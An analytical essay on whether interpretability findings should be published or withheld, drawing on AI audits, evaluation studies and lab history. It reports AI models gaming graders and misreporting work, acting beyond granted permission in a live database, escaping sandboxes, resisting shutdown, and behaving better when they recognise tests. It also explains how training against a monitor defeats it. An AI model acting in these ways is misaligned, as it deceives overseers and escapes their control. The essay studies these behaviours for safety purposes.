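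## When withholding preserves a finding's safety value

When a group keeps a mechanism to itself, the research was worth doing only if the group alone can get enough safety benefit from it. The third premise of the 2023 argument is that it can, because understanding is valuable even if few people have it. In the simple model, this premise is a claim about the private value *v*. The best evidence for the premise comes from AI companies, which can apply a finding to a model that hardly anyone else can examine.

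### Auditing a model before release

Most interpretability methods need a model's activations, and Anthropic does not publish the weights that produce them, so an outsider who reads about a new probe can't run it on Claude. Anthropic's own teams can run it before release, while there is still time to retrain the model or add safeguards.

Anthropic describes such audits in system cards, which developers publish alongside a model to report its abilities and safety tests. In February 2026, Anthropic tried several interpretability tools on Claude Opus 4.6, including sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. For the April audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also built an automated pipeline to flag suspicious transcripts from training, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that audit's methods.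 In the same audit, amplifying internal patterns linked to positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, and amplifying those linked to negative emotions made it take fewer.

The audit of Claude Opus 4.7, also in April, produced a finding that ordinary testing would have missed. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that the model mentioned evaluation in fewer than 1% of transcripts from the basic behavioural audit. But when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. So the model probably behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them. Anthropic released the model without fully resolving this.

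The July audit of Claude Opus 5 examined individual cases more closely. Its main tool, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, was a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activations at each token into a short English description. A Claude-based investigator read these descriptions alongside the transcripts, looking for descriptions that did not match the model's stated reasoning. Claude then grouped the results, and people reviewed them.

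In one transcript, the model was checking expense claims and noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the autoencoder produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", although nothing in the prompt mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. In another transcript, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database. The model used a workaround without asking, and the autoencoder's descriptions just before it acted referred to an approval the user had never given.

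These readings can show that a model acts on imagined permission, and Anthropic can then train the model to correct that specific fault. The transcript alone shows only that the model broke a rule.

They have limits, however. Anthropic mostly studied an earlier snapshot of the model, not the released one. It also ran the tool on transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, so the tool mainly explained known misbehaviour and did little to find misbehaviour that had looked innocent. The tool's descriptions can also be wrong. An earlier tool of this kind could invent content, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, and Anthropic relied on it only where the same concept kept appearing across tokens.

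### What the audits changed

Interpretability has changed how Anthropic describes its models more than how it rates them. In June, Anthropic reported in its summary of Claude Mythos 5 that the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive as it took them. Only the internal analyses could indicate this. But in its summary of Opus 5, Anthropic bases its favourable view of the model's alignment on behavioural tests and monitoring of internal use, and presents the interpretability results in a later part about how far to trust those tests.

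The clearest change in Anthropic's judgement that year had another cause. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. It kept the rating at "low" three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. These audits have therefore had real but modest private value, since so far they have mostly explained problems and raised doubts about other tests.

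The audits are also weak evidence for secrecy, because much of the method was public. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues published the natural language autoencoder in 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists papers on activation oracles and an open-source tool, Petri, in which AI agents build test situations for other models. Anthropic kept the model to itself, but it could use these methods on Claude just as well after publishing them.

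The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides a better example of a method that was useful before its release. When AISI tested Opus 5, it made its scenarios more realistic using what it described as forthcoming research with Anthropic and others. In 9.8% of the unprompted runs, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test, a low rate that AISI attributes mainly to the new methods. This collaboration is close to the trusted network that Soares proposed, though it is tiny and its members plan to publish.

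### Checking an audit from outside

When a company audits its own model with a secret method, everyone else has to take its word for the results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google's overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro often amounted to saying that a test had been informative without giving the result. He found the same fault, less often, in Anthropic's much longer document. Interpretability results are even harder to take on trust than the general safety tests he was writing about, because readers can't check them on the model.

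Anthropic accepts part of this objection. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company as writing in late 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", an eval being a safety test. It advised developers to document their test settings so that others can reproduce the results. Amodei had already argued that governments should require companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that companies could learn from each other and the public could see which were behaving responsibly.

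A company can meet the objection partway by showing its methods to a few outsiders. Anthropic printed AISI's findings on Opus 5 word for word, including the warning that every model tested could tell the evaluations from real use when asked to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out the company's case that its models are safe enough, includes a section on what the public version leaves out. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, questioned that report's methodology in October 2026 but affirmed that the risk was low. Such outside review doesn't need publication, but it depends on the company choosing its reviewers well and giving them enough access. A few reviewers will also miss some errors that a wider readership would find.

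The closeness that makes a finding useful to its developer also makes internal-use harm (*i*) more likely. One commenter under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team felt substantial pressure to produce insights useful for the company's capabilities work. Another expected the team to have almost full control over its research, with the company influencing it mainly through hiring and culture. Neither had direct evidence. If the first commenter is right, a private finding may help capabilities most in the same place that it helps safety most.

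### Tests that training can spoil

Some findings lose value when other people learn about them, even if those people learn nothing about building stronger systems. Pupils who see exam questions in advance can learn the answers without learning the subject, and then their marks no longer measure what they know. Similarly, a held-out AI safety test measures well only while developers have not trained the tested systems on it or against it.

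Suppose 100 out of 1,000 candidate models are deceptive. A detector flags 90% of the deceptive models and 10% of the honest ones. A developer who discards every flagged model keeps 820, of which 10 (about 1.2%) are deceptive.

Now suppose that the developer instead retrains every flagged model until it passes. This cures half of the 90 deceptive models the detector caught and teaches the other half to pass while still deceptive. All 1,000 models now pass, and 55 of them are deceptive, down from 100, but a pass no longer distinguishes deceptive models from honest ones. A second, equally accurate detector that nobody had trained against would catch about 50 of the 55 and reduce the share of deceptive models among those that pass to 0.6%. This assumes that learning to pass the first detector doesn't help a model pass the second.

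Hobbhahn and Chan call this "leaking the alignment test set." They list it among the smaller risks of publishing and recommend keeping some tests in reserve. There is some evidence that the problem is real. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a monitor of a model's written reasoning became much less reliable once they trained the model against it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic refers to a practice of not training on the model's written reasoning, which would help keep that reasoning useful as evidence.

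The danger also complicates Amodei's medical comparison. He imagines developers scanning a model, treating it and scanning it again, as a doctor uses an MRI before and after giving a drug. The second MRI is still informative because the drug acts on the disease, but training that targets the scan's result can improve that result without fixing the fault. Goodfire's plan to guide training with interpretability faces this problem. Nanda thinks people should try combining interpretability with human feedback in training, partly to find out whether this "just breaks the interpretability techniques" and makes failures harder to see.

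In the simple model, publication left the private value unchanged. For a held-out test, it may not. If *d* is the private value that publication destroys, publishing is better than withholding only when

*b* > *h* + *d*

The deception detector in the earlier example had *b* = 3 and *h* = 1, so releasing it had a net benefit of 2. If publication also reduced the detector's value to its holders by 2.5, releasing it would have a net loss of 0.5. This loss of value gives researchers a reason to withhold a finding even if it has no capability externality, which is a different argument from the one Soares and Bushnaq made.

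The size of *d* depends on who holds the test. A company that publishes its own detector can still decide not to train against it, so it mainly needs to keep its auditors' tools away from its training team. An evaluator such as AISI can't make that decision, because other organisations train the models it tests. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for tests that an outside evaluator applies to many companies.

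Even an evaluator doesn't have to hide everything. Examining bodies publish the syllabus and old papers and keep only the next paper secret. Likewise, an evaluator could describe how its detector works and how often it fails, but withhold the exact version in use, the examples it was built from and the score at which it raises an alarm. Researchers could compare methods on models they know to be faulty. Anthropic's AuditBench, a public set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours that researchers implanted, exists for this purpose. Once an evaluator replaced a detector, it could publish the old one in full.

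Publishing a description of a tool while keeping one version of it secret is a good compromise, but it may not fully protect the secret version. A company could use the description to build its own copy and train a model against that. The more similar the copy is to the original, the more likely this training is to defeat both. Sparse autoencoders are inconsistent enough that a copy might differ a good deal, but two simple probes for the same concept could be nearly identical.

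### Models that read about their tests

A model might also learn about a test from published text, even if no developer deliberately trains against the test. Developers could filter such text out of training data, but Hobbhahn and Chan, who also raised this risk, did not expect any filter to be perfect.

Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on public web pages, and the model's knowledge extends to May 2026. Descriptions of activation oracles and AuditBench were online by then, so they may have been in the training data. Even if they were, the model might not be able to use them to pass a test.

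Models have become better at recognising tests. AISI showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one a synthetic imitation, and asked which was real. Opus 5 chose correctly 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7, released three months earlier. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

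That suspicion makes the sandbox results hard to interpret. In over 1,800 scenarios, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running them safely, and gave them tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The decline may reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

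It is much less clear that publication caused any of this. AISI noted that its test tasks involved higher stakes than ordinary use, and a model can recognize a test from those stakes without having read a paper about it. More realistic tests would help with that, but keeping the method secret would not.

The best evidence that reading matters comes from behaviour rather than tests. In January 2025, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents stating that Claude often engages in reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), without examples of how to do it. Reward hacking roughly doubled in the largest model, while documents stating that Claude never does this reduced the behaviour. But the training used up to 150 million tokens of such text, far more than a few researchers could write about one threat, and standard safety training afterwards removed the increase.

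One more paper about a detector probably changes a model's inclinations very little. A fact about how a test works could matter more, since a model may need to learn it only once to use it. Nobody has shown this happening with an interpretability method, and the possibility is a reason for caution but not a strong reason for secrecy.

Authors can also reduce the risk without keeping a finding fully private. Anthropic says its crawler does not open pages that require a password, so a forum could keep a post from that crawler by showing it only to registered users. But other companies' crawlers may behave differently, someone may copy the post elsewhere, and AI agents working inside a laboratory may be able to read even a private document.

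### Partial methods that look complete

Some safety methods solve one part of a problem but not a harder part. For example, a method might reliably give a model the right goal to train on but do nothing about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal. A participant in a LessWrong debate about publication argued that the inventor of such a method might have reason to hide it, even if it added nothing to capabilities. Well-resourced companies might mistake it for a full solution and build something dangerous before anyone could persuade them otherwise.

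The total risk is the chance that a company deploys a system multiplied by the chance that the deployed system causes a catastrophe. Suppose a nervous company has a 50% chance of deploying a system that, once deployed, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 10%. A partial method reduces the 20% to 12%, but it also reassures the company, which now deploys for certain, so the total rises to 12%. If the company had been 90% likely to deploy without the method, the method would have reduced the total from 18% to 12%.

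The argument therefore depends on whether companies would otherwise wait. Another participant in the debate thought they would not, and expected the leading laboratories to press ahead whatever safety methods existed. In that case, even a flawed precaution is better than none. Later events give this view some support. Mowshowitz reproduces a criticism that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy abandons its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. The first participant partly accepted the other's point, but still worried about companies that agree a full solution will be necessary someday but believe their current system isn't dangerous yet.

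Publishing the method with a clear account of its flaws is a remedy when readers agree that the flaws matter. A company that doesn't believe in deceptive alignment will not be put off by a warning that the method fails to prevent it.

Interpretability seems especially prone to this kind of mistake because looking inside a model sounds more conclusive than questioning it. A company could use a probe like the one that caught the planted sleeper agent, get a clean result and treat its model as free of deception. Keeping the probe secret would prevent that error, but it would also stop other companies from catching the cases the probe can detect.

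Withholding a partial method from everyone also leaves its inventor to finish the solution alone. The participant who raised the worry thought it implausible that one person could do this, and preferred sharing the method with perhaps five or twenty people at first. Even restricting it to a small group makes sense only if the inventor is confident that the method solves a narrow problem and that others will mistake it for more. Inventors can't easily judge either point before anyone else has examined the method.

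## When withholding wastes a finding's safety value

A developer that keeps a safety method private protects only its own models. Other developers build their models without it, so the value of a withheld finding depends on who builds the dangerous system, and nobody knows that in advance.

### One finding and five developers

Suppose five companies are racing to build a very powerful AI system. Each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system matters. That system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. One company then discovers a method for finding certain hidden faults during training, which halves the risk for any company that uses the method.

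If that company keeps the finding to itself, the total risk falls from 20% to 18%, because the finding helps only if its holder finishes first. If all five companies use it, the risk falls to 10%. In the simple model, the private value is two percentage points and the release benefit is eight. Withholding is better only if publication adds more than eight points of risk, for instance by speeding up the development of powerful systems and leaving less time for other safety work.

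The holder's position in the race makes a large difference:

| Situation | Risk without the finding | Risk if one group withholds it | Risk if all five companies use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder is as likely as the others to finish first | 20% | 18% | 10% |
| Holder has a 60% chance of finishing first | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Holder is a university group with no model of its own | 20% | 20% | 10% |
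| All five companies finish, and any of the systems can cause a catastrophe | 67% | 63% | 41% |

The case for withholding a finding is strongest when the holder is well ahead and weakest for a university group, which achieves nothing by keeping it private.

These figures probably overstate the private value. A company that invests in this kind of research is likely to be more careful than its rivals, so it needs the finding less. If its own system had only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, halving that would reduce the total risk by one point in the first situation instead of two. The figures also overstate the benefit of release, because rivals may ignore a published method. If only two of the four rivals used it, publication would reduce the risk to 14%, which is still a much larger reduction than withholding brings. Sharing the finding through a trusted network could recover some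 of the safety value lost by withholding, provided the other developers joined and followed its rules.

### The hopes for sparse autoencoders

The example also assumes that the finding is correct. A group that shares nothing may rely on a mistaken finding for years, and the history of sparse autoencoders suggests that this could easily happen.

In October 2023, Anthropic announced that it had used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of a small language model into understandable features. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, the company felt for the first time that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". The software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote on his blog, in *8th October 2023*, that Anthropic appeared to have made a major breakthrough. The next year, Anthropic applied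 the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and Google DeepMind listed its interpretability team's two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing basic research on them.

In an online exchange that the interpretability researcher Sam Marks later copied to LessWrong, a member of the DeepMind team recalled people hoping that sparse autoencoders would find things in a model that nobody had thought to look for, represent each one crisply, and ideally account for everything in the activations. Some hoped this would allow "enumerative safety", which Marks understands to require an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes.

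### Tests against simpler methods

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers could not check directly whether an autoencoder had found them. They mostly measured how accurately it rebuilt the activations and how few features it needed. Neither number shows whether the features are useful.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the DeepMind team tried using the method to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, a practical task, with Google's openly available model Gemma 2. Their training examples included several jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. They tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other datasets, including jailbreaks that had not appeared in training and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

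They expected the autoencoder to help with these unfamiliar examples. An ordinary linear probe uses the whole activation and can rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe that uses only a few features, each standing for a real concept, should be less likely to do so.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features it fitted the training data well but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the information the task required.

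The autoencoders did help to debug the data, because their features revealed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could detect accidental patterns about as well. They also compared autoencoder probes with ordinary ones under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and incorrect labels, and did not find the advantage they had hoped for. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong alternative.

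Kantamneni and Engels were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but two members of the DeepMind team co-wrote their paper, so the two studies are not fully independent. Smith and colleagues also cited negative results from other groups on steering a model's behaviour and on removing knowledge from a model. They wrote that their own results were disheartening but would not have been enough to make them change direction. Because of those results and the outside work together, the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

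Marks disputed what the DeepMind experiment showed. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar examples, so the failure counted more against interpretability in general than against this method. Another commenter argued that an ordinary probe is close to the ideal tool when researchers already have labelled examples of a concept, so a fairer test would be whether the features predict what a model does next. The DeepMind researcher replied that the decision was based on several failed applications and a growing list of technical faults, not on this one experiment. He wrote that finding uses for sparse autoencoders should not be so hard if they were as good as people had hoped.

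In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov published a harsher test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. On activations from real models, they compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they constrained either the directions of the features or the pattern of when the features switch on to random values.

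| Test | Random versions | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features look | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing behaviour by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The scores are so close that the usual tests cannot show whether an autoencoder has learned anything meaningful. The trained features may still be meaningful, and a better test might distinguish them from the random ones.

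Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, but expect less from them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, describes them as a powerful tool for discovering unexpected things inside a model, such as a hidden goal researchers had planted. When people already know what they are looking for, it recommends building a dataset for it instead. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present the autoencoders' features as one approximate way of dividing up the activations, not as the model's true concepts.

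Another fault, called absorption, occurs when a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for words starting with S may fail to activate on "short" because a separate "short" feature activates instead. A feature for deception could have similar gaps, and a safety team that trusted it would not know where they were.

### If one laboratory had kept the method

If Anthropic had developed sparse autoencoders in 2023 and told nobody, it would have had encouraging evidence, because the autoencoders reconstructed activations well and people could make sense of many of the features. But it would not have had the DeepMind experiment, the MIT comparison or the random versions.

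Google DeepMind's account suggests that a strong team can go wrong in this position. The team spent much of 2024 on the method and later concluded that it had made "significant tactical errors", mainly by measuring progress through reconstruction and sparsity instead of practical tasks. It felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper behind the 2023 announcement, it had learned little about whether autoencoders could deliver an interpretable account of a model. The team made these mistakes in an open field, with other groups working on the same method.

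A laboratory can, however, discover that its own method is weak. The DeepMind team got its disappointing result from an experiment it ran on its own company's model, and Anthropic might have done the same. But the team changed direction only after seeing that other people's applications had failed too. A laboratory working alone would have had fewer failures to compare, and colleagues who had built their careers on the method might have blamed each failure on a poor choice of task.

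Openness also helped spread the mistake. Many groups took up sparse autoencoders because Anthropic's results looked promising, and some of that effort might otherwise have gone into plain probes. If the method had stayed private, one laboratory would have wasted its time instead of many. However, that laboratory might also have relied on the method when deciding whether a model was safe to release, and an undetected error there is worse for safety than wasted research.

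The simple model can include this danger. Suppose that a finding has a 30% chance of being wrong. If it is right, it is worth 3 to its holder, as before. If it is wrong and somebody notices, it is worth nothing, and if nobody notices, it does 2 units of harm because the holder trusts a model that it shouldn't. A holder with a 20% chance of noticing the error alone gets a private value of

0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.62

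If outside readers raise the chance of noticing to 80%, the value rises only slightly, to 1.98. But the drop from 3 to 1.62 nearly eliminates the case for private research. In the main example, with a release harm of 10 and a release benefit of 4, the team could accept a leak probability of up to 0.25. At a value of 1.62, it could accept only about 0.02. Publication would still do more harm than good, so a team that can't check its own work well should probably choose another project.

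Other interpretability findings have needed correction from outside. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, described a well-known method for changing a fact inside a language model. Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. Later work found that the edit had added a very strong new association that drowned out the old one, although it had seemed to replace the old fact. If the Eiffel Tower was mentioned first, such a model might even say that Barack Obama was born in Rome.

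A developer might release a model's weights believing it had deleted the model's knowledge of biological weapons, when it had only suppressed that knowledge. Nanda says that people with full control of a model can undo this kind of suppression quite easily.

But people may overlook a finding even after it is published. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, a commenter recalled work from 2023 showing that a very simple method worked well for both classifying and steering. It subtracted one average activation from another, which is essentially how the sleeper agent was caught. The result appeared only as a figure in a larger paper, and the commenter thought it should have received more attention. Many of the people who could have used it probably never saw it.

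### Tools that improve through use

A withheld method also misses the improvements that come from many people using it. The commenter 1a3orn made this argument under Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. 1a3orn suggested that people underestimate the drawbacks of secrecy because they think of interpretability as a mostly theoretical subject, in which a small group can eventually find one big insight and keep it to themselves.

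1a3orn sees interpretability partly as a way of making tools, and tools become good through thousands of small changes. Early cars went through many versions before they resembled modern ones. PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use to build neural networks, became more powerful because thousands of people complained, fixed faults, added options and rewrote parts of it. If interpretability succeeds in the same way, it will produce an excellent software package that any PyTorch user can run on their own models. A closed group would struggle to build that because it would have too few users.

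The commenter, 1a3orn, accepts that such a package would probably speed up capabilities, but compares two worlds five years ahead. In one, AI capabilities are six months further on, and everyone can easily look inside their models and does so to improve them. In the other, capabilities are six months behind and the tools do not exist. 1a3orn prefers the first.

The trade depends on how many companies use the finding. In the earlier example with five companies, a finding that all of them used cut the risk by ten points. Giving up six months for that is worthwhile unless the lost time adds more than ten points. If only one company used the tools, the cut would be two points, and the trade could easily be a bad one. Companies that consider inspection a delay might not use even excellent free software. A company that found the tools useful for debugging would have a commercial reason to run them,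 but that usefulness would also bring the capability gain.

The history of sparse autoencoders supports part of 1a3orn's account. After 2023, researchers at several organisations produced new versions. One fixes the number of features that can switch on, so engineers no longer have to choose a penalty by trial and error. Another learns a separate threshold for each feature. Researchers also released large sets of trained autoencoders for open models and built a common benchmark for comparing them. Smith and colleagues single out Matryoshka autoencoders, a fairly small change to the training objective that seems to have substantially reduced absorption.

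But years of small improvements did not solve the main problem. Barez and colleagues report that better reconstruction and sparsity do not reliably improve results in practical applications. Cars improved because drivers noticed when they broke down. For a long time, most people improving sparse autoencoders did not rely on them for anything, so faults that would have mattered to users had little effect on the design. Publication brings the improvement 1a3orn describes only if people use the tool on tasks where they can see it fail.

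1a3orn admits that the tool picture could be wrong and that the truth is probably a mix of tools and insights. If the insight picture is closer to the truth, secrecy does much less damage to the research, because a few good people could make the decisive discovery without thousands of users. Publishing that discovery would also give capabilities researchers the whole insight at once. Soares's advice to close the research as it approaches important results fits the insight picture.

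Even then, the insight would have to reach whoever builds the dangerous system. If a group discovered the principle in private and never told the other four developers, those developers' systems would be as dangerous as before. On the insight picture, withholding therefore makes more sense during discovery than when companies are deploying powerful models.

### MIRI's private programme

The closest test of keeping a whole research programme private is MIRI's 2018 policy of keeping most results internal. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to the dangers of open publication, at a time when AI researchers routinely posted their papers online.

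Besides its fear of advancing AI capabilities, MIRI had practical reasons for withholding research. It thought that half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders and that its researchers would make faster progress if they did not have to explain and defend their intuitions to a wide audience. It also expected the central problems to require conceptual advances that each depended on earlier ones, and believed that small communities often make such advances.

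MIRI supported this version of the insight picture with examples from the history of science. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by intuition and recorded them in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Archimedes could solve some calculus problems thousands of years before others made calculus a teachable method.

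The examples also show that keeping a finding private can prevent others from building on it. Maxwell could condense Faraday's work only because he could read it. Archimedes's intuitions did little for calculus as long as nobody could pass them on.

MIRI's programme, which began in 2017, sought new foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. It was not interpretability research, though one aim was to find kinds of reasoning that people could follow from the start.

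The programme had considerable support. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2019) reported adding eight research staff in two years, with a ninth due to start in February. Around the same time, it said it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results.

A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They thought the work was going too slowly given how soon powerful AI might arrive. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, though some of this paid for other research and for moving staff during the pandemic. Some researchers left MIRI, and others tried to rescue the work. MIRI (2024) described its alignment research ambitions in 2021 and 2022 as "scaled-back".

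One failure is weak evidence that secrecy was to blame. MIRI did not list secrecy as a cause, and research this ambitious usually fails anyway. If such projects failed 90% of the time in public and 95% of the time in private, one private failure would barely change anyone's opinion of secrecy. MIRI was also pessimistic about most of the alignment work others were doing in public.

The outcome is better evidence of what happens after a private programme fails. Soares was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, a difficult subject or a flawed theory. Experienced outsiders might have helped him decide, but they had not seen the work. Researchers who later tried something similar could not find out what MIRI had already tried. By contrast, Marks and the DeepMind team could argue in public about why sparse autoencoders had disappointed, and other people could run better tests.

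MIRI did have a reason to stay silent about the failure. Some of its staff, including Soares, still had hope in the underlying theory, so publishing might have released an idea that could later work. That reason does not apply to every failed project. A report that a method does not help detect harmful requests, for instance, gives capabilities researchers very little they can use and saves other safety teams from repeating the attempt. Publishing negative results therefore often does much good and little harm. Smith and colleagues did not think their negative results suited a paper, so they published them as informal notes, which took less work and still reached the researchers who needed them.

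### Outsiders with older models

Secrecy inside companies also makes outside research less useful. The leading companies rarely publish the weights or detailed designs of their best models, so independent researchers have to study smaller or older ones, and their findings may not hold for the best models.

This matters more for some findings than for others. The principle behind induction heads seems to carry over from tiny models to much larger ones, but other results may depend on details of a model's design. SoLU, for example, made a network noticeably easier to interpret by changing only one part of it, so an undisclosed change could also make a network harder to interpret.

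The evidence on sparse autoencoders comes largely from two families of open models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, according to Barez and colleagues, and it is unclear whether the results apply to other models. Researchers mostly develop and check these methods on models with one or two billion parameters. OpenAI researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, but outsiders can't repeat the work because the model's weights are not public.

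Some problems also appear first in the newest models. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The rate rose to about 8% when its researchers suppressed the direction linked to recognising tests, a method they later used on Opus 4.7. According to *A Pragmatic Vision*, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. Researchers who had only an older model that rarely recognised tests could not have made this comparison.

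Nanda is more optimistic about what outsiders can do. He described an investigation into a model that interfered with attempts to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and found that it was trying to finish its task. When the team told the model that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, it stopped resisting. This required no special access, and Nanda said anyone could do similar work on a good open model. But the method relied on written reasoning, and outsiders can't examine a closed model's internals for evidence.

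If a laboratory finds that a safety method fails on large models but doesn't publish the result, independent researchers may spend a year discovering the same failure on small ones. Or they may conclude that the method works, if the failure appears only at a scale they cannot reach.

Following Soares's call for secrecy about direct capabilities research would add to these losses. A company that did so would hide its new architectures and training methods, so outside interpretability researchers would know even less about current systems. The company could let selected researchers examine a model's activations without publishing its design, but independent researchers and students, who make up many of the field's newcomers, would still be limited to models they could access.

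## How long a finding stays private, and who still has it

A company that withholds a finding immediately gives up outside criticism and help, whether or not the finding stays secret. If competitors learn it a few months later, the company has gained very little in return. The fourth premise of the 2023 argument is that a small group can keep what it learns to itself. Whether a group can do this depends mostly on the kind of finding and on how many people need to know it.

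### Why ideas escape more easily than models

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined how AI companies could protect the techniques and know-how that improve their systems. A company can keep a model's weights, which are a very large file, on a few guarded servers, but an idea is in code, meeting notes, chat messages and the memory of everyone who has worked with it. The study found no strong link between an idea's value and how hard it is to steal. For example, the attention mechanism behind the transformer changed the whole field, but an idea that compact could leak through an overheard phone call.

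Interpretability findings vary in the same way. A set of trained autoencoders for a large model is a large file and is of little use to anyone without the model, whereas a solution to superposition might fit in a paragraph.

Some ideas are also visible in a product. When OpenAI released o1, outsiders could see that a model gave better answers if it reasoned at length first, but they may not be able to see a small change to training. A finding that a company uses only to audit its models is also hard to detect unless the company describes the audit. If the company uses the same finding to make its models cheaper, competitors will notice the price and look for the cause, and many more of its own engineers will need to know the method. This kind of internal use therefore raises the leak probability *p* as well as doing harm of its own.

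The RAND team identified 44 ways thieves could get in and asked experts in AI and security to rate them. Several seemed feasible even for the weakest attacker, an amateur with up to $1,000 and a few days to spend. These included exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. The experts worried most about people, including staff who talk too freely at conferences or social events. The ratings are judgements about how easy a leak would be, not counts of actual leaks.

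Companies can reduce the risk. The lowest two of RAND's five security levels are ordinary good practice, and a normal company could probably manage the third, which adds formal programmes against insider threats. To resist a capable foreign intelligence service, a laboratory might need isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on its researchers' travel and conversations. An interpretability team with that much protection would lose most of the free exchange that Soares wanted within his network.

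A stolen idea is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A leak to amateurs is therefore less worrying than a leak to other AI companies, which departing staff often join.

### Staff who change employer

By 2023 the leading companies had become reluctant to publish even basic details of their models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observed that improvements in efficiency were by then spreading mainly through employees who switched companies. This is plausible because studies of other industries, summarised in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), found that firms acquire know-how by hiring engineers from knowledgeable competitors.

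The leading AI companies hire from the same small pool of researchers. Google paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, and part of the team from his start-up, Character.ai. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Two months later, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) described the leading companies as a connected ecosystem in which they also invest in one another and buy each other's services.

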